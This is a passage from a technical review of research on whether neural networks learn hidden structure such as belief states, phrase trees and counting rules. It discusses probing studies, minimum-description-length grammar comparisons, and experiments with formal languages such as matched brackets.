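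Liu and colleagues describe these conditions as mild, but several are demanding. Mess3 fails the fourth because its state never becomes certain. The sixth is in tension with the conclusion. By Bayes's rule, if seeing one token instead of another doesn't change the odds on any concept, then knowing the concepts doesn't change the odds between those two tokens. Read strictly, the condition describes text in which the concepts barely help to predict which of the tokens used in the proof will appear. Liu and colleagues intend it for the concepts relevant to a given passage, which makes it less demanding but also makes it less clear how much the proof still establishes.

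Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem but test it only weakly. In simulations with binary concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the fourth assumption suggests. For real models, including Llama and Pythia, they used 27 concepts, each with examples that differ only in that concept. For each concept, they compared the direction from one side's examples to the other's with the direction a trained classifier uses to tell the two sides apart. These directions matched within a concept and mostly did not match across concepts. But a classifier's direction tends to line up with the difference between the examples it was trained on, whatever causes that difference.

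### From known sources to ordinary text

In most of these experiments, the researchers could calculate the correct belief and fit a probe to it, but nobody knows the hidden states of ordinary text or their correct probabilities. The first experiments used sources with three to five states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that the full belief for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold it only in compressed form. One such form would be a separate belief about each cause, but the experiments with five artificial sources do not show that the causes of language can be separated this way.

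Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief-like structures in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, without knowing in advance what they would represent. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped related features and found thirteen groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few alternatives would. Such a shape is weak evidence of beliefs, because unrelated features can each cover part of a triangle and together fill it, even if the model does not represent a mixture of possibilities. The main test was whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the thirteen groups passed, and none of the three control groups made from randomly assigned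 features did.

The most promising group seemed to separate first-, second- and third-person language. Levinson tried to steer the model's output by moving its activations towards one corner of the shape, and this group scored highest, at 0.42. But a random control group scored 0.36, most of the other groups did no better than the controls, and text near the second-person corner was not recognisably in the second person. The group's predictive advantage appeared only near the corners of the triangle and disappeared in the interior, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary. They suggest that some features in a large model work together as beliefs would, but not yet that the model tracks a hidden state of the text.

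## Sentence structure: learning phrase grammar from word strings

Linguists can describe one hidden cause of ordinary text in detail, even though nobody can list its hidden states. Words group into phrases, phrases group into larger phrases, and the resulting tree governs which strings of words a speaker produces but never appears in the text. English yes/no questions are the standard test of whether a learner has found this tree. A speaker turns "The dog that has barked is hungry" into a question by moving *is* to the front, which gives "Is the dog that has barked hungry?" The sentence has two auxiliaries (verbs such as *is*, *has* and *does*), and the speaker moves *is* because it belongs to the main clause, even though *has* comes first. Moving *has* instead would give "Has the dog that barked is hungry?", which is not English.

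### Two rules that fit the same sentences

"The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" under two different rules. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary. A learner who has heard only simple questions cannot tell which rule is right. The rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, but children seldom hear such questions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences that adults address to children, and puts the figure at 0.22 per cent in its own study. Yet children consistently follow the hierarchical rule before they are five. The linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that people are born with a bias towards phrase structure, an argument known as the poverty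 of the stimulus.

The case is also a problem for the compression argument. On questions that fit both rules, the rules make the same predictions and give the same code length. If a network prefers one rule, something other than those questions must explain why.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, studied the puzzle by training neural networks. They used a small grammar to generate sentences such as "the newts do see my yak who does fly", each followed by a marker indicating whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In training, the network formed questions only from sentences whose first auxiliary was also the main one. It practiced copying sentences like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never turned them into questions. The researchers then tested it on forming questions from sentences of this kind and looked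 at the first word of its output. Starting with *do* indicated the hierarchical rule, which moves the main auxiliary, while starting with *don't* indicated the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary.

Each model was a pair of recurrent networks, one to read the sentence and one to write the output. Most designs did well on familiar kinds of sentence, but their median scores on the held-out questions ranged from 1 to 78 per cent. The GRU and the LSTM, two types of network that engineers often treat as interchangeable, scored 78 and 5 per cent with the same attention mechanism. In one design, models that differed only in their random seed scored anywhere from 17 to 90 per cent. Only models that received the correct tree for each sentence preferred the hierarchical rule both on this task and on a second one, changing the tense of verbs. In 2020, the evidence suggested that networks would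 not reliably learn phrase structure from word strings alone.

### Predicting every word

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that what a network learns depends heavily on what it has to predict. McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks to predict only the output, whereas a language model must also predict the input sentence, word by word. Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on five tasks: forming questions in English and in German, turning active sentences passive, changing past tense to present, and making a verb agree with its subject. The training data fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. On the held-out sentences, a network that followed the hierarchical rule would score 100 per cent and one that followed the linear rule would score 0.

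They compared five training objectives:

- language modelling, which counts the loss on every token of the input and output;
- sequence-to-sequence training, in which one network reads the input, another writes the output, and only the output counts;
- prefix language modelling, which uses a single network but again counts only the output;
- classification, in which the network just names the right auxiliary or other key word;
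- cloze completion, in which it fills in blanks.

Nearly all the networks scored close to 100 per cent on familiar kinds of sentence, but only those trained by language modelling did well on the held-out sentences of every task. They averaged about 75 per cent on English questions and on tense, and close to 100 per cent on the other tasks. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when Ahuja and colleagues trained it as a language model, but not when they trained it sequence-to-sequence. Changing the size and depth of the networks did not make the other objectives match language modelling on English questions. The closest, a 12-layer prefix model, scored 60 per cent. Some prefix models matched language modelling on German questions and passives, so predicting the input is not always necessary for doing well on held-out sentences.

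Sequence-to-sequence training also scored well on tense, but probably for another reason. The subject of the main verb is always the first noun in that dataset, so a network can succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun. A probe recovered grammatical categories such as "singular noun" with 99 per cent accuracy from the language model's final layer, but with only 50 per cent accuracy from the sequence-to-sequence network.

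The advantage of language modelling makes sense if phrase structure helps to predict the input. After "the newts that do love my yak", the next auxiliary must be *do* or *don't*, because the subject is *newts*, even though *yak* is nearer. A language model has to predict this auxiliary from the words before it, whereas a network that only copies the sentence already has it in the input. What the language model learns from making such predictions may also help it form questions.

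Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples fixed, changed only the sentences that the network had to copy, and trained 50 networks on each version. When every relative clause came at the end of its sentence, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. Networks strongly favoured the rule if every sentence they copied had a clause inside its subject, which is called *centre embedding*. With the clause at the end, the main verb directly follows its subject, so the last word or two is enough to predict the verb's form. Centre embedding puts a clause of varying length between the subject and the verb.

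In Qin and colleagues' experiments on tense, raising the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5 to 50 per cent also improved performance on held-out sentences without centre embedding. This counts against the simpler explanation that copying centre-embedded sentences just makes the held-out ones look familiar. Together, the two studies are good evidence for a modest form of the compression argument. The networks tended to learn phrase structure when it helped them predict words somewhere in the data, and then applied it where the data fit more than one rule.

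### The shorter grammar

Ahuja and colleagues also asked whether the hierarchical rule gives a simpler account of the data as a whole. They followed a method that Amy Perfors and colleagues had applied to children's language in 2011, which compares grammars by Bayes's rule:

p(grammar | data) ∝ p(grammar) × p(data | grammar)

The first factor, the prior, is larger for simpler grammars. Each additional phrase symbol halves it, for instance, and so does each additional rule for a symbol, apart from the cost of spelling the rule out. The second factor, the likelihood, measures how well the grammar fits. Taking −log₂ of both turns the product into a sum:

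−log₂ p(grammar) − log₂ p(data | grammar)

This is |H| + |D:H|, the quantity that the minimum description length principle minimises, where the model H is the grammar. The most probable grammar is therefore the one with the shortest total description.

Ahuja and colleagues applied the method to the agreement task, with sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims". They wrote two grammars by hand: a phrase grammar, in which verbs agree with their subjects, and a linear grammar, which produces words from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. The data were 120 sentence types that both grammars allow, where a type is a pattern such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". The phrase grammar needed 25 phrase symbols and 38 rules, while the linear grammar needed 41 symbols and 63 rules. The phrase grammar is smaller because it can define a noun phrase once and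 reuse it, whereas a left-to-right grammar has to keep track separately of each place where one can occur. They added two extremes for comparison: a plain list of the sentence types, which amounts to memorisation, and a grammar in which any category can follow any other. The results, converted from natural logarithms to bits, are as follows.

| Grammar | Grammar itself (120 types) | Data under it (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
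|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase grammar | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 293 |
| Linear grammar | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 317 |
| List of sentence types | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 449 |
| Any order | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 248 |

With 120 types, the phrase grammar is the shortest overall, and transformers trained on sentences of those types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. The last column is for a smaller dataset of 12 types, which has smaller grammars. There the any-order grammar is the shortest, and the transformers chose the hierarchical form of the verb about half the time. The match between the shortest grammar and the transformers' behaviour is looser here, because a grammar that allows any order does not favour either agreement rule. Grammar length also cannot explain why a two-layer transformer trained on the 12 types followed the linear rule while deeper ones had no preference.

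The data column matters most for the compression argument. The linear grammar fits the 120 types better than the phrase grammar by 33 bits, and the list fits better still. Minimising only the loss would therefore give a learner no reason to choose the phrase grammar over either of them. The phrase grammar's only advantage is that it is shorter, and next-token training does not measure the length of a grammar.

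The comparison also counts each sentence type once, although the networks trained on 50,000 sentences. If every sentence counted, the linear grammar would save about 0.28 bits per sentence and make up for its extra length after about 1,300 sentences. The list would overtake the phrase grammar after about 7,800 and would be the shortest description at 50,000. Either the networks behaved as if simplicity mattered more than it does in this full count, or they learned the phrase rule for another reason, such as its being easier to reach through small changes to the weights. The phrase grammar's lead also depends on how well the competing grammar is written. An automatic search for simpler grammars reduced the lead over the linear grammar from 330 bits to 97. Ahuja and colleagues present the match as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain either grammar.

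### When the learned rule changes

A single network can hold both rules. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model partway through training, when it got 30 per cent of the held-out questions right, and searched for groups of attention heads that could do the task alone. One group scored 100 per cent on those questions. Another scored 0 on them, as the linear rule predicts, but answered familiar questions perfectly. The linear group appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5 per cent. The search still found both near the end of training, at 300,000 steps. It found no such groups in untrained networks, so it did not create them. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the linear group never formed.

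This helps explain why longer training can change the rule a network follows. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) describes "structural grokking", in which a transformer moves to the hierarchical rule long after its performance on familiar sentences has stopped improving. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. When they mixed sentences of both kinds, some networks settled on the hierarchical rule, some on the linear rule, and others swung between the two until training ended. All had nearly the same training loss and perfect scores on familiar sentences, so measuring how well they compressed the data would not have distinguished them.

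The variety of the copied sentences also mattered. When they had fewer than five different tree shapes, networks applied the hierarchical rule to the shapes they had seen and failed on new ones. With 50 or more shapes, networks reliably learned a general rule. Training was unstable between these two levels. A network can therefore appear to have learned a general rule of grammar when it has only learned to apply the rule to a few tree shapes.

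Most of these question scores depend on a single word. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also measured the probability of the complete question. Their ordinary transformer usually put the right auxiliary first, but it gave the complete question formed by the linear rule a higher probability than the correct one, so it must often have started correctly and gone wrong later. Choosing the right auxiliary is therefore weaker evidence of phrase structure than forming the right question. The best result came from a transformer with a built-in *stack*, a last-in-first-out memory that parsing programs use to track unfinished phrases. It produced the whole question correctly 32 per cent of the time, while earlier networks typically scored 0. These transformers had only about 200,000 weights, compared with 18 million in Ahuja and colleagues'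 question experiments, so larger ones may do better.

### Reading the tree from the activations

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for the tree inside the network. They generated text from artificial *context-free grammars*, whose rules replace one symbol with a sequence of others regardless of what surrounds it. Generation starts from a root symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain. The tree records which symbol produced which. Their main grammars had seven levels, and each rule produced two or three symbols. The text used only the tokens 1, 2 and 3, in strings often about 300 tokens long. Almost any short stretch could have come from several symbols, so working out the tree requires considering large parts of the string together.

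They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small (86 million weights) on 4.9 billion tokens of such text. They then trained linear probes on the final layer to predict the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy for the hardest grammar.

| Level of the symbol | Untrained network | Original GPT-2 design | Relative attention | Fixed attention |
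|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 71.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two above | 49.9 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| Three above | 44.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Four above | 59.1 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Just below the root | 68.6 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

"Relative attention" depends on the distance between tokens as well as their content. The untrained network provides a baseline for how accurate a probe can be when the network has learned nothing. This baseline is high at some levels, but the trained networks score well above it at every level. DeBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in blanks, reached only 77.5 per cent at the level just below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the neighbouring tokens are usually enough to fill a blank, so learning this task depends less on working out the larger phrases.

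The probes behind the table could combine activations from the whole string. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried probes that read only a single position or its immediate neighbours, and these worked at the last token of each phrase. A next-token predictor should have the information there. The tokens at the start of a phrase fit several symbols, but once the phrase is complete, its symbol constrains what can follow.

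The attention patterns suggest how the network might compute the tree. The standard way to parse such strings is *dynamic programming*, which solves small problems first and stores the answers for use in larger ones. Suppose tokens 1 to 5 can form a phrase B, tokens 6 to 9 can form a phrase C, and the grammar has a rule A → B C. Then tokens 1 to 9 can form an A. If a transformer stores information about each phrase at the phrase's last token, token 9 has to attend to token 5 to combine B and C. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the ends of phrases did attend most strongly to the nearest earlier phrase ends.

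They call this strong evidence that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming, but the results for the network in the table's last column weaken that claim. Each of its attention heads averages a fixed number of recent tokens, so its attention cannot depend on where phrases end. Its tree was still just as easy to decode, and it predicted the text better than the original GPT-2 design, though not as well as relative attention. Some transformers may parse by looking back to phrase ends, but a network can learn most of the structure without doing so.

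Without interventions, researchers also can't tell whether the network uses the decoded tree to predict. Nor do the strings always determine a unique tree, because different grammars can give every string the same probability while grouping its tokens differently. For example, a rule that produces three symbols at once is equivalent to a pair of rules that first group two of them. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately chose grammars with one natural tree. Linguists disagree about the trees for many English sentences, and a probe that succeeds with one version of a tree may succeed equally well with another.

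### Why deeper structure takes more data

Allen-Zhu and Li gave their networks as much text as they needed. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) calculates how much text a network should need to learn each level of a tree. In the paper's artificial language, every tree has the same shape. Each level has *v* possible symbols, each symbol can expand in *m* equally likely ways, and no two symbols share an expansion. The network predicts the last token from the ones before it.

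Two tokens carry information about each other because they have a common ancestor in the tree. The more levels separate them from it, the more random choices intervene and the weaker their correlation. If the closest common ancestor is ℓ levels up, the typical squared correlation is about 1/(*v*³*m*^(2ℓ−1)). Estimating it from *P* training examples brings a squared sampling error of about 1/(*v*²*P*). The correlation stands out from the noise once it is larger than the error, which happens at about

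*P* = *v* × *m*^(2ℓ−1)

leaving out a factor that is the same for all levels. With 32 symbols and 8 expansions each, the first level requires about 256 examples, the second about 16,000 and the third about a million. Each further level multiplies the requirement by *m*², here 64.

A learner can also use these correlations to find the hidden symbols. Different pairs of tokens that come from the same symbol have the same correlations with the token to be predicted, so the learner can group them together. It can then treat the groups as new tokens and repeat the process one level up. The alternative is to count whole strings. If each symbol expands into two, a third-level symbol covers eight tokens and involves seven choices of expansion, which gives 32 × 8⁷, or about 67 million, possible strings. Finding the hidden symbols takes about a sixtieth as many examples as counting strings, and the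 advantage grows with every level. This comparison puts the compression argument in quantitative terms. When data is limited, a learner that represents the hidden causes can predict well after far fewer examples than one that counts strings.

The test loss of transformers trained on this language fell in steps, near the predicted training set sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also tested convolutional networks, a simpler type whose layers they matched to the tree, with two kinds of change to the input. One replaced a hidden symbol, and the other kept the symbol but replaced the tokens under it with others that it could have produced. Once the training set passed the predicted size for a level, the deeper layers responded to the first change and hardly at all to the second, which means they represented the symbol rather than its wording. There is still no proof that training by small adjustments must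 work this way, and real sentences, unlike those in this language, have trees of many shapes and expressions with more than one possible parent.

On real text, Cagnetta and Wyart tested only the part of the theory that concerns distance. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between characters falls off as a power of the distance between them, with an exponent of about 1.4. From this, the theory predicts that a network needs about seven times as much training text to double the length of context it can use. The losses of transformers trained on different amounts of Shakespeare and Wikipedia, with different context lengths, fitted this kind of relation well. This supports the link between the amount of training text and usable context length, but it does not show that the networks learned phrase trees from Shakespeare.

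### Syntax in models of ordinary text

Ordinary text contains sentences that separate the two question rules. Even if they make up only 0.22 per cent of sentences, a billion words would include about 200,000 of them, assuming ten words to a sentence. A large language model can therefore learn the hierarchical rule from direct examples, so its success with such questions is weak evidence of which rule it would learn without them. Yang and colleagues trained models on far less text, between 10 and 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read. After only 10 million words, the models did better than chance on questions and on three other constructions that linguists cite in the debate about innateness, but they improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew. Three added learning biases, two of them specific to language, improved the models' grammar in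 general but did not consistently help with these constructions.

Researchers can test whether large models use a representation of syntax by intervening on their activations. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "What did the girl like?", *what* is the object of *like* but comes at the front, leaving a gap after the verb. Relative clauses such as "the book that the girl liked" also have a gap. Boguraev and colleagues copied part of a model's activations from one sentence into another, and concluded that large language models arrive at similar abstract analyses of the different constructions.

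However, *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the method chooses which direction in the activations to change by searching for the one that best produces the desired output. This gives it some freedom to find the effect being tested, so an effect on the kind of sentence used in the search is weaker evidence than one that carries over to a different construction. The paper also reports that the interventions work better when the subjects of the two sentences are both animate or both inanimate. This should make no difference if the models represent the gap purely as a matter of grammar. They seem to have learned to combine phrase structure with information about the kinds of things that words refer to.

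## Counting and bracket languages: when the training loss prefers an approximation to the rule

Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars for subject-verb agreement and found that the grammar with the shortest total description did not encode the data most compactly. Training a network only on the loss might therefore move it away from a correct rule even after it has learned that rule. Researchers have tested this with artificial languages whose rules they know exactly.

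### Languages with a short, exact rule

The simplest of these languages consists of some number *n* of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s: *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on. In the version that Abudy and colleagues use, each *a* leads to another *a* with probability 0.7 and to the first *b* with probability 0.3. After that nothing is left to chance, because the source emits *b*'s until they match the *a*'s and then ends the string. The latent variable is the number of *a*'s still unmatched. A predictor that tracks it pays only for the choice of *n*, which on average costs

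(−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7) / 0.3 = 2.94 bits per string

Languages of matched brackets, or *Dyck languages*, work in a similar way. With one kind of bracket, a predictor needs only a count of the open brackets. With two kinds, it must also track the order in which they opened, because ([]) is correct and ([)] is not, so it needs a stack instead of a counter. Abudy and colleagues added a language with equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, a language of nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a "toy English" built from *dogs*, *chase*, *sleep* and *think that*. Toy English has relative clauses, as in "dogs chase dogs dogs chase", where the last two words identify which dogs the first dogs chase.

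### Networks that follow the rule perfectly

Abudy and colleagues call a network *golden* if it gives every possible next token its true probability at every step. Their golden network for the *a*-*b* language comes from *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021). Its single hidden unit serves as a counter. Each *a* adds 2 to the counter, and a constant bias subtracts 1 at every step, so the count rises by 1 with each *a* and falls by 1 with each *b*.

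The network has three output units, for *a*, *b* and the end of the string, and rescales their values to sum to 1. During the *a*'s, the units for *a* and *b* hold 7/3 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Once the *b*'s begin, the unit for *a* turns negative, which counts as zero, while the unit for *b* stays at 1 until the count reaches zero. The unit for the end of the string always holds about 0.0000003, which makes almost no difference until the unit for *b* also drops to zero. The end of the string then gets probability 1, because its unit holds the only positive value. Lan, Geyer and colleagues prove that the network is correct to within a millionth for every *n*.

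For two kinds of bracket, they built a network by hand that stores the whole stack of open brackets as one base-3 integer. To open a bracket, the network multiplies the integer by 3 and adds 1 for a square bracket or 2 for a round one. After `[(`, the integer is 1 × 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the next bracket to close must be round. To close it, the network divides by 3 and drops the remainder, which leaves 1, the square bracket.

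These networks show that the space that training searches contains a correct solution. If training starts from a golden network and uses a suitable objective, it should either keep that network or replace it with one that predicts at least as well.

### Whether training keeps the rule

Abudy and colleagues tested this with *free-form* recurrent networks, in which units can connect in any arrangement and each unit can have its own activation function. They compared four objectives. The first was the training loss alone, |D:H|. The second was the MDL objective, |H| + |D:H|, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network. The other two instead added a standard penalty on the size of the weights, either L1, the sum of their absolute values, or L2, the sum of their squares.

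To measure |H|, they wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded its sign, numerator and denominator. The code for a whole number consists of as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits in this code, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes 57. MDL therefore favours weights that are simple to write as fractions. An L2 penalty favours weights close to zero, so it ranks these two in the opposite order, with a penalty of 0.0005 for 0.02234 and 0.16 for 2/5.

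This measure of |H| changes in jumps as a weight changes, so gradient descent, which follows the slope of the objective, cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which uses only each network's score. They ran 500 populations of 500 networks and included the golden network at the start. At each step, the algorithm picks two networks at random and replaces the worse one with a randomly changed copy of the better one. A change can alter a weight or activation function, or add or remove a unit or connection. When the objective was the loss alone, they limited |H| to about three times the golden network's value, because otherwise the networks could grow indefinitely.

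Their test sets contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability. For the *a*-*b* language, they tested values of *n* up to 1,000 above the largest in training. A random sample would usually have missed the rare strings on which a flawed network does worst.

The table shows the percentage difference between the code length under each selected network and the best possible code length. A negative number means the network compressed the data better than the true rule does.

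| Language | Loss alone, training data | Loss alone, test data | L1, test data | L2, test data | MDL, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*'s then *b*'s | −2.8 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| *a*'s, *b*'s then *c*'s | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| One kind of bracket | −2.5 | 15.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | −6.1 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 2.0 |
| Nested sums | −4.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
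| Toy English | −4.0 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 2.0 |

For the *a*-*b* language, the network selected by the loss alone encoded the 500 training strings in 1,488 bits, 44 fewer than the golden network, which implements the true rule. But describing the network itself took 430 bits, compared with 139 for the golden network. MDL minimizes the sum of the two lengths, so the 291 extra bits outweighed the 44 saved, and the MDL search selected a 139-bit network.

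The exact size of some of these gaps means little. On the *a*-*b* test set, the network selected by the loss alone gave zero probability to tokens that can occur, so it ruled out strings that belong to the language and its code length was infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which adds 33 bits every time such a token appears. A smaller constant would have made the gap wider than 13 per cent.

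MDL did not always keep the exact rule either. With two kinds of bracket, it replaced the 579-bit golden network with a 327-bit network that predicts slightly worse. This made the total description of 500 strings shorter, because the approximation adds only 9 bits to the encoding of the data. When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights to change, MDL found an exact solution of 490 bits. At 9 bits per 500 strings, this solution would give a shorter total description than the approximation after about 9,000 strings. That estimate fits an earlier result by Lan, Geyer and colleagues, who trained on 20,000 strings of this kind. Their hand-built stack network had a better MDL score than anything their search found, so the objective favoured the rule, but the search, which began with random networks, did not find it.

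The gap also depends on how much the search can change. With the architecture fixed and no penalty, the test gap for the *a*-*b* language was only 0.2 per cent, so most of the original 13 per cent came from letting the network grow. In the richer languages, changing the weights alone was enough to produce large gaps of 19.5 per cent for two kinds of bracket and 38.4 per cent for toy English.

Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks by gradient descent on the three simplest languages, for which the networks didn't need discontinuous activation functions. With no penalty, the setting closest to ordinary training, the networks moved only slightly away from the rule. The gap rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for the *a*-*b* language and from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent for the language with one kind of bracket. The bracket gap rose further with a penalty, to 5.0 per cent under L1 and 4.4 per cent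 under L2.

### What the training loss rewards

A finite sample never matches the true probabilities exactly. Of 500 strings in the *a*-*b* language, about 150 should be *ab*, but a sample could easily contain 160. A network that predicts a *b* after the first *a* with probability 0.32 instead of 0.3 would save about 0.7 bits on that sample. It can make similar savings after the second *a*, the third, and so on. If the longest string in the sample has 20 *a*'s, the network can save another 1.7 bits by predicting a *b* with certainty after the 20th *a*, although this rules out every longer string. Each of these adjustments lowers the training loss, which has no term for the units and digits needed to store them.

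The loss also barely rewards correct counting beyond the lengths seen in training. Only about seven strings in a trillion have 73 or more *a*'s, so a predictor that miscounts only those strings has practically the same expected code length as one that always counts correctly.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained LSTMs on the *a*-*b* language in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the penalty, the starting weights and the rule for stopping early. They used training strings up to *n* = 21 and chose the network with the lowest loss on strings from *n* = 22 to 71. This network handled every string up to *n* = 72, but at *n* = 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* too few. It had developed an imprecise counter that drifted as the string grew longer.

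They also built a golden LSTM by hand that, unlike the trained network, counts correctly at any length. The two networks had the same training loss to three decimal places, so the loss did not separate them. To keep its count exact, the golden LSTM has to hold its gates (the parts that control what the memory keeps) fully open or shut, which it does with weights of 127 or more. Its L2 penalty was therefore nearly 900 times that of the trained network, so L2 strongly favoured the network that counts incorrectly. MDL favoured the golden network, which scored about 3,900 against 5,900 for the trained one (lower is better).

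Lan, Chemla and Katzir then varied the golden network's weights along two random directions. With L1 or L2, they found nearby networks that scored better but made more mistakes, while with MDL the golden network had the best score. They point out that they searched only a small part of the space, so a flawed network elsewhere could still score better than the golden one.

A high accuracy score can hide this kind of failure. In the earlier experiments by Lan, Geyer and colleagues, the best standard recurrent network reached 99.8 per cent on the predictable tokens of long *a*-*b* strings. A network that always predicted another *b* would score about the same, because the test strings averaged over 500 *b*'s and each had only one end. The networks trained with MDL reached 100 per cent, starting from random networks rather than golden ones.

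### More data, other training methods and transformers

All these networks are tiny, and Abudy and colleagues used one random seed and one sample of each language. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) also objects that bracket and counting languages lack many properties of natural languages, so they may be a poor guide to how networks learn natural languages. Still, the results show that the loss can be lower for an approximation than for the exact rule, even when the network can represent the rule. They do not show how often this happens in a large language model.

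Large models are also trained on far more data relative to the complexity of such rules. This reduces the relative benefit of fitting accidental patterns, because the total saving stays roughly constant as the sample grows. A saving of 44 bits is 2.8 per cent of the code length for 500 strings, but a negligible share for a billion. More data helps much less with long strings. The longest of 500 strings in the *a*-*b* language typically has about 20 *a*'s, and the longest of a billion has only about 60. A network trained on a billion strings could still start miscounting at 73 *a*'s with almost no effect on its loss.

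A better training objective may not be enough to make a model learn the exact rule. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a form of MDL for transformers that can be used with gradient descent. The paper tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A transformer trained from random weights learned the training strings perfectly but got only 60 per cent of longer ones right, compared with 56 per cent after ordinary training. A transformer that started from weights compiled from a hand-written program got every longer string right. Describing this second model took about 870 bits, compared with 2.8 million for the first. The objective therefore heavily favoured the exact rule, but gradient descent from random weights did not find it. The search also failed to reach the objective's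 minimum with the two kinds of bracket.

A model's description length is easier to measure than to use as a training objective. Prequential coding, which encodes each stretch of data before the model trains on it, includes this length implicitly. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the code length of the data under the final model from the prequential code length. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this difference is on average at least the description length of the trained weights in a code suited to the training procedure. In their experiments with image classifiers, the difference also closely tracked how much worse the networks did on new images than on training images.

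Transformers may do better at counting than the recurrent networks did. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of tasks on which an idealised learner is certain to generalise to longer inputs if its training inputs are long enough. The class includes every task that can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Matched brackets of one kind and equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s are both such tasks. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that transformers trained in the ordinary way also generalise to longer inputs on the C-RASP tasks that researchers have tried. Parity cannot be solved in C-RASP, which is consistent with the poor results above.

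*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding which *regular* languages (those a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise) belong to C-RASP. Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150, and membership in C-RASP predicted success better than earlier classifications did. Whether a network extends a rule to longer strings therefore depends partly on how well the rule suits the network's architecture, not only on how short the rule is.

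These results qualify the claim that standard training cannot find exact rules, but they do not show that minimising the loss is enough to find them. The idealised learner in Huang and colleagues' theorem also minimises a penalty on the number of layers and attention heads, the precision and size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. Ordinary training has no such explicit penalty, though they argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect on distant attention. Tests at three times the training length are also much less demanding than a proof for every *n*.

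### When the shortest description is a shortcut

A preference for short descriptions does not guarantee the right rule outside the training range. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with the *a*-*b* language, written with 0s and 1s. A learner sees every string of up to four digits, each labelled by whether it belongs to the language. Only 01 and 0011 do. A rule that lists just these two strings fits all the data and can be shorter than a rule that counts, so MDL may select the list, which wrongly rejects 000111. The list has to grow as the training strings get longer, while the counting rule does not, so MDL favours the counting rule only once the training range is wide enough.

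The usual guarantee for MDL does not exclude such shortcuts. If a rule of *k* bits fits *m* randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples is at most

(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

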